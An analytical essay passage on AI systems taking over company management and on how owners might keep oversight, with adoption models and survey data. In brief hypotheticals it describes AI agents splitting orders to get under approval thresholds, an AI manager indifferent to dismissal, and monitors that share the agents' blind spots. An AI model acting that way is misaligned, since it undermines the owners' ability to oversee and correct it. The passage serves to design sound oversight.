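Shareholders in large companies have long had a weaker form of this power. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that the owners of large American corporations no longer controlled them. Dissent's *The Corporation in America* summarizes their view that stockholders were passive and that their only real power was to sell their shares. Managers might worry about losing shareholders' confidence, but this restrained them only imperfectly. Selling also doesn't stop whatever the seller disliked, because the buyer gets the same small stake and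 the same managers.

Later historians have questioned how general the separation of ownership and control was. Cheffins and Bank (2009) reviewed this research in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* and accepted that ownership and control vary a good deal among American public companies. They still considered the separation a suitable starting point for studying those companies.

Owners can have little say in a company for decades without any AI, and many shareholders have profited from this. But the control they gave up went to human managers, who could explain their decisions to a journalist or a judge. At stage 4, the managers' control passes to an AI system, and there may be no person who can explain a decision.

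The family that owns the wholesaler is in a stronger position than scattered shareholders, but it still needs a reason to dismiss the system. If its only evidence is the system's own reports, it may not find one until the company runs short of money. An AI system also may not care about being dismissed, so the threat may not improve its behavior as it might a human chief executive's. The system's supplier does want to keep the customer, but may not know how the system is treating this particular wholesaler.

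The more it costs to dismiss an AI system, the less control the owners get from being able to dismiss it. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can stop him afterward at a cost. She does so only if the harm is greater than the cost. If dismissing the AI system would cost the wholesaler $600,000 in disruption and higher prices, the owners would tolerate up to $600,000 in harm from bad decisions, and the AI would decide within that range. Hendrycks expects the cost of switching off AI to keep rising as people come to depend on it.

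The owners would also have to choose a replacement. If they pick another AI system, they have decided which system runs the company but not what the company does. If all the available systems would draw up roughly the same plan, the choice makes little difference.

None of the three answers holds for every company, but stage 4 seems the best default. By stage 3, executives have usually lost control of individual decisions, but they can still set goals and check whether the company is meeting them. At stage 4, the AI system also chooses the goals and, unless the company pays for another source of information, supplies the evidence that they are good. The owners may be able to regain control by dismissing the system while doing so is still practical, but the right to dismiss it doesn't give them control in the meantime.

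### Can a company delegate the decisions and keep the direction?

The main counterargument is that nobody needs to read all 8,000 decisions. Executives have long relied on exception reports, samples and auditors, and AI could make all of these cheaper. That seems right, but each method works only under certain conditions.

Exception reporting means the agents handle ordinary cases and refer unusual ones to a person. Somebody other than the agents has to define what counts as unusual, and the definition has to be hard to evade. If the agents need approval for orders above $20,000, they might place two orders of $11,000 simply because it is faster. The rule should also depend on how hard a decision is to reverse. A person can review an order for napkins after it is placed, because a phone call can cancel it, but has to approve a three-year contract for cooking oil before anyone signs it.

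Sampling works best on common or long-running errors and, as the arithmetic above shows, is slow to find rare ones. The wholesaler could improve it by always including the largest orders, orders with new suppliers and any that would be expensive to undo, and choosing the rest at random. The agents shouldn't know in advance which orders a person will read. The company also has to keep some reviewers who could do the buying themselves.

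An AI auditor can read every decision. Suppose that eight of the day's 8,000 decisions are bad, and that the auditor catches 90% of the bad ones but also wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It sends the executives about 87 alerts, of which about seven are real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them takes each executive just under an hour a day, and on average less than one bad decision gets through. A random sample of 80 decisions would usually include no bad ones. But the executives would have to stay attentive even though eleven out of twelve alerts are false, and supervisors tend to become complacent about alarms that are usually false. If there were ten times as many decisions, the alerts would take each executive about nine hours a day.

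These figures also assume that the auditor doesn't share the agents' blind spots. At Anthropic's office shop, the AI manager shared the shopkeeper's. If the auditor can't detect half of the bad decisions because it has the same training as the agents or lacks the same information, more than four a day get through. The wholesaler should therefore get its auditor from a different developer and give it the original invoices, bank records and delivery receipts, rather than the agents' summaries. The board should hire the auditor and receive its reports directly, because the auditor isn't independent if the AI system that runs the company can choose or replace it.

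People would also need to check the auditor by reading some of the decisions it passed. This would take far less time than reading all 8,000, but without this check the board would rely on AI for everything it knows.

Green proposes that before government agencies adopt an algorithm, they show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and that the public then review and approve their case. A company could also test its oversight in advance. Before the wholesaler moves from stage 2 to stage 3, it could plant 20 bad orders among those the executives are due to review, and cancel any they miss before the orders reach a supplier. If the executives catch 15, they probably catch about 75% of similar errors, give or take 20 percentage points. If they catch two, their approval is already close to nominal, and the company should find out why before it gives the agents more to do.

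## How fast could organizations move through the stages under commercial pressure?

Planting bad orders to test the reviewers takes time, and a wholesaler whose rivals are cutting prices may think it has none to spare. The pressure can come from existing rivals that hand work to AI one department at a time, or from a new wholesaler that never has human buyers or managers and takes the older firm's customers.

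On the first route, existing companies have to change how their people work, and most do this slowly. The second route doesn't require consent from anyone inside those companies, but a new company has to find customers, a warehouse and money. If the existing companies copy the newcomers quickly, the newcomers lose their advantage and stay small, though the industry ends up just as automated.

### How long would new companies take to win?

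A standard equation for one kind of company displacing another is

ds/dt = g·s(1 − s)

where s is the market share of AI-run companies, t is time in years and g is their growth advantage, meaning the growth rate of their sales minus the growth rate of everyone else's. The share rises slowly at first because there are few AI-run companies, and slowly at the end because there are few customers left to win. If g stays constant, going from share s₀ to share s₁ takes

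t = (1/g) · ln[s₁(1 − s₀) / (s₀(1 − s₁))]

For a rise from 1% to 50% of sales, the logarithm is about 4.6. The rise takes about 23 years if AI-run companies' sales grow 22% a year relative to their rivals' (g = 0.2), and 4.6 years if they grow 2.7-fold a year relative to their rivals' (g = 1).

A starting share of 1% is a high estimate, since hardly any companies are at stage 4 or 5. Going from 0.01% of the market to 1% takes as long as going from 1% to 50%, so a new kind of company can spend half the time it takes to reach 50% too small for most people to notice.

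A constant g is also unrealistic. Judging by the café in Stockholm, g may still be negative for AI-run companies, in which case their share would shrink. g could then rise as AI improves. If g starts at zero and increases by 0.1 every year, their share grows from 1% to 50% in just under ten years.

### What sets the growth advantage

The advantage begins with lower costs. Suppose the wholesaler spends $75 million a year, with $60 million going to goods, $11.2 million to frontline staff and middle managers, and the rest to executives, rent and trucks. Of the $11.2 million, $6.2 million pays for 60 frontline desk workers and 32 middle managers. A rival that used AI for all the work of those 92 people would save at most 8% of total costs, before paying for the AI. A software company that spends 70% of its budget on desk salaries could save far more. A builder spends most of its money on materials,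 machines and people on site, so it might save less than the wholesaler.

Lower costs lead to growth only if customers switch and the company can serve them. A software company can rent more computing power within hours, and its customers can often cancel a subscription within a month. A builder needs licenses, crews and a record of finished buildings, and a client whose building is half finished won't change contractors to save 5%. My guess is that g could approach 1 in some kinds of software but stay below 0.1 in construction until robots can do much of the site work.

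Software sellers also face competition from their own customers, which the equation leaves out. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

### Why electric factories took forty years

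The best-known argument for a slow change is "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. He described how one steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through long shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came later, when each machine got its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in new single-story buildings. Meanwhile, owners had little reason to scrap old factories that still ran.

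Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over half by the early 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations opened. That rise corresponds to a g of about 0.14 in the equation.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021) why such a period can look like failure. Companies spend money and working hours on training and new procedures, which statisticians mostly don't count as output, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, when the new procedures pay off. They estimated that counting the investments connected with computers and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above its official level at the end of 2017. This explanation is hard to apply to AI because in the second year, a technology that will pay off in ten years can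 look the same as one that never will.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and companies as separate processes. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as organizations and laws change, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more human work to consist of directing and controlling AI, which would keep companies from reaching stages 4 and 5.

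The comparison with factories adopting electric motors is weakest for desk work. The wholesaler's purchasing already runs on computers, so it can replace a buyer with an AI system without altering its building. The system can also help redesign the work around itself, which a motor could not do. But it still has to learn what nobody wrote down, such as which hotel is closing its kitchen.

### Where adoption stands

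The U.S. Census Bureau asks American employers every two weeks whether they have used AI in any part of the business. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It was 25.0% for the two weeks to November 1, but by then the bureau had changed the wording to "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

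The rise from 17.3% to 24.6% corresponds to a g of about 0.5. At that rate, half of employers would be using AI by about the end of 2028, and AI would be spreading more than three times as fast as electric motors did. But David's figures measure the share of factories' power that came from electricity, while a company counts as using AI if one employee asks a chatbot to write an advertisement.

In recent surveys, an average of 33.5% of companies with 100 to 249 employees, the wholesaler's size, reported using AI, compared with 40.7% of larger companies. Wholesalers use AI less than the national average, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Census*. So a typical wholesaler of this size has probably not reached stage 1.

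Most companies that use AI haven't gone far beyond stage 1. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 66% of users relied on AI only to help people with their tasks, and that AI had reduced employment at just 2% of firms. Companies that used AI in more of their functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to have cut jobs, as we would expect from the stages.

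Large companies are expanding their use of AI agents faster than smaller ones. In McKinsey's survey, conducted in May and June 2026, 40% of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22%. The share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit also stayed flat, at 37%. That would be expected at the bottom of a J-curve, before the gains from adoption appear, but also if the agents weren't very useful.

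Companies have been fairly good at predicting whether they will use AI, but much worse at predicting how it will affect jobs. In early 2025, about 9% expected to be using AI by the middle of the year, and roughly that share were, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% of the 2026 respondents said it had.

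### More code, but not much more software

Programming shows that a company can speed up one step of its work much more than it increases its final output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers before and after they adopted AI tools. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 180% more batches of changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. Across four app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

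Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because they still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort at the next step. A simplified version with one such step and equal weights is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished work, A is what AI produces and H is human effort on the next step, all starting at 1. Doubling A raises Y by 21%. Even unlimited A raises it by only 26%. Doubling both doubles Y.

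The study isn't a controlled experiment, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use. If its explanation is right, though, the bottleneck gives companies a reason to move to the next stage. Once AI writes far more than people can review, the cheapest way to finish more work may be to let AI do the reviewing too, which would remove both the delay and the human check.

### Reasons to expect a faster change

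AI agents can complete much longer tasks than they could a year ago. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 it found that this task length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, though later estimates are closer to four months. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in a test that spring. If task length doubled every four months from 16 hours, it would pass 2,000 hours, about a working year, in mid-2028.

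That is not a reliable estimate of when AI can do a year of a manager's job, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and a company needs more than a 50% success rate. Anthropic (2026) also found that human help matters a great deal. In METR's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about two hours. In ordinary chats, where users can split up the work and correct mistakes, it succeeded half the time on tasks of about 19 hours. Users tend to bring tasks they expect the model to handle, but the gap suggests that AI can help with long projects at stage 1 well before it can finish them alone.

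The price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 also dropped more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*. But companies use more AI as prices fall, and they prefer the newest models. A McKinsey senior fellow observed that the amount of text companies process with AI has grown faster than the price of processing it has fallen. About a fifth of the survey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

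Some new companies are already very small for their revenue. Lovable, a Swedish startup whose product builds apps from written descriptions, said in July 2025 that it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue with 45 employees, or about $2.2 million per employee. Part of this revenue goes to the companies that supply its AI models, which have their own employees. The press also rarely reports revenue per employee at startups that fail. Because people run Lovable, it is stronger evidence that companies can be small than that AI can run them.

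Older companies have begun to cut staff and cite AI as the reason. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools let smaller teams do more, and the share price jumped. Block's workforce had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2023, so earlier overhiring may explain part of the cut. But if investors reward such announcements before anyone can check the results, other companies will feel pressure to make similar cuts.

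Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, cut about 20% of its staff while reporting record revenue, according to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*. Its chief executive said most of them were "measurers", a group in which he included middle managers and internal auditors. A company that cuts its auditors as it adds AI agents may be removing the people best placed to notice when the agents go wrong. (The manager cuts of 2025 and 2026 at other companies had several causes besides AI.)

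### Companies that hired people again

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a reversal. Its AI assistant, introduced in 2024, handled 2.3 million customer requests in its first month, about two-thirds of the total, and Klarna claimed it did as much work as 700 employees, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ-бумеранг* (2026). The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said the workforce had shrunk by about 40%, partly because of AI and partly because people left during a hiring freeze (新浪网, *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%*, 2026).

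In 2025 Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, and Siemiatkowski acknowledged that it had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs. AI still answers routine questions, and people handle the complicated ones. Klarna therefore moved only part of the way back from stage 2, and its total staff had fallen a great deal by then.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot would handle calls. Staff and their union pointed out that calls were increasing, and in August the bank admitted its mistake and offered to let the employees stay. *Şirketlerin "insansız çalışma" hayali duvara çarptı* (Karaca, 2026) reports that Meta also backed away from planned layoffs after AI delivered less than the company had expected.

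Press accounts can make reversals sound more common than they are. Many of them include Ford's 350 veteran engineers, but IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that Ford hired or promoted them over three years and has not said that it dismissed them because of AI. In a survey described in the same article, 32% of 2,000 American hiring managers said their organizations had eliminated a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. The staffing firm Robert Half, which earns money when companies hire, ran the survey.

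The reversals are good evidence that companies can misjudge what their staff do, but they are only weak evidence that the next attempt will fail. Whether a company can reverse also depends on when it tries. Klarna did so while it could still recruit people who knew how to do the work.

### What slows each stage

| Brake | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stages 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error costs | Small errors, many of which managers catch | The same error across a department | Rare, large and slow to show |
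| Liability | The company pays for the agent's mistakes | Staff may also sue over how software treats them | Directors must still supervise |
| Regulation | Licensed work needs a licensed person | Rules on software that manages people | Many companies need a human director |
| Insurance | Policies may exclude AI | Policies may exclude AI | Directors' cover may cost more |
| Customers | Some want to talk to a person | Most don't see who manages | Banks and large customers may ask who is in charge |
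| Staff | Can object, strike or leave | Managers can ignore the software | Few are left to object |

Errors already reduce the gains from AI at stage 1. Anthropic had estimated that AI could raise American productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year, but lowered its estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after accounting for tasks that Claude fails. At later stages there may be nobody checking the AI's answers, so errors can also do harm when the company acts on them.

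Much of the protection for jobs comes from barriers other than AI's limits, such as customers' preferences, regulation or cost. *Why Midmarket CEOs Should Rethink the ‘More AI + More Layoffs’ Equation* (Goodwin, 2025) cites a survey of 20,000 American workers in which 15.1% of jobs were at least half automated, but only 6% were both highly automated and free of such barriers. By that count, the barriers protect about three-fifths of highly automated jobs. They can last for decades, as licensing has in medicine, or disappear quickly if a cheaper competitor changes what customers will accept.

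Customers' preferences also create demand for human workers. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 23% of small businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work. But businesses were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. Skipping a hire avoids most of the resistance in the table because no employee loses a job.

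The EU's AI Act treats software used to hire, fire or evaluate workers as high-risk and will require human oversight of it. That requirement could slow stage 3 in the wholesaler's warehouse, where software would manage people. It would have little effect in purchasing, because after stage 2 the agents there have no human staff to manage.

Insurance could slow delegation more than regulation, since a company that can't insure its AI agents' mistakes has to bear the losses itself. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that AIG, W. R. Berkley and another insurer had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from corporate policies. Insurers could later speed up delegation by charging companies less if they used agents, should claims records show that agents made fewer costly mistakes than human buyers.

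Staff and customers resist most at stages 2 and 3, while liability and the damage a single error can do matter most at the highest stages. A company that gets past stage 3 therefore meets less resistance from staff and customers just as its mistakes become more harmful.

### Does the pressure weaken near the top?

The financial pressure from salaries is weaker at the executive level. If the wholesaler's eight executives earn $200,000 each, replacing them saves $1.6 million a year, or about 2% of its costs, compared with $11.2 million for replacing the frontline staff and middle managers. Executives are also unlikely to start by replacing themselves.

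A board could still gain more from better decisions than from lower salaries. An AI system that negotiated 3% off the cost of goods would save $1.8 million, more than all eight executives are paid. But the executives could adopt the AI's plan and keep their jobs and the credit. They have much more reason to protect their jobs than their control over decisions. An executive whose bonus depends on profit has a reason to approve a plan she expects to raise profit, even if she didn't write it and can't fully judge it.

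Competition also pushes organizations to spend less time on approval, as in Critch's story of the board that stops checking in. This pressure would be strong in online retail and weak in construction, where a bid can take weeks anyway.

New companies avoid the problem of reluctant executives, since a founder who starts with AI agents has no executives to dismiss. She would still have to stop making the decisions herself for the company to reach stage 4. An owner who wants money more than control might do that, as might an investor who owns 50 such companies and can't direct each one. I therefore expect the first profitable AI-run organizations to be small, new and online, while large companies keep human executives who decide less and less.

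### Forecasts with dates

Most forecasts concern jobs or productivity, and few say when AI will run companies. These are some of the clearer ones:

| Who | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur (February 2026) | 18 months left for office work | About August 2027 |
| McKinsey's respondents (2026) | 39% expect AI to shrink their workforce | Mid-2027 |
| Daniel Miessler, a security specialist (December 2025) | Most companies organized as before 2023 are in danger of going out of business | 2028 |
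| Executives in four countries (early 2026) | AI raises productivity by 1.4% and cuts employment by 0.7% | About 2029 |
| Anthropic (January 2026) | AI adds 1.0 to 1.2 points a year to American productivity growth | Over about ten years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | AI transforms the economy | Over decades |

Miessler told Fortune that the ideal number of ordinary workers at a company is zero (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero’*). Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, answered that people without wages can't buy what the companies make. That objection applies if every company eliminates its workers at once, as in Citrini Research's scenario, but it doesn't stop any single company from doing so.

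The equation gives a rough test of Miessler's date. For new companies alone to meet it, their share might have to rise from 1% at the start of 2026 to 20% by the end of 2028. That requires a g of about 1.07, meaning their sales would have to nearly triple every year relative to everyone else's. Individual startups can grow that fast, but whole industries very rarely change so quickly. Miessler could still be right if existing companies reorganize quickly and drive the slower ones out, but so far few report cutting jobs because of AI.

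The executives' forecast comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their companies in the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, less than half of the roughly 3% implied by Anthropic's lower estimate of 1.0 percentage point a year. The executives know their own companies, but they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Anthropic knows its models well, but it also sells them, which could bias its estimate.

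The disagreement is mostly about how much companies must learn before better AI makes a difference. If each company has to redesign its work by trial and error, as factory owners did, doubling the length of task that AI can complete won't double the speed of change. If AI can do the redesigning, or if new companies can skip it, the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect could shrink to years in industries where customers switch easily.

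The McKinsey forecast will be the first of these that can be checked directly. If the 39% figure for expected job cuts is as far off as the 32% figure was a year earlier, about 17% will report cuts in mid-2027. A result near 39% would be the survey's first sign that companies are reorganizing as fast as they say they will.
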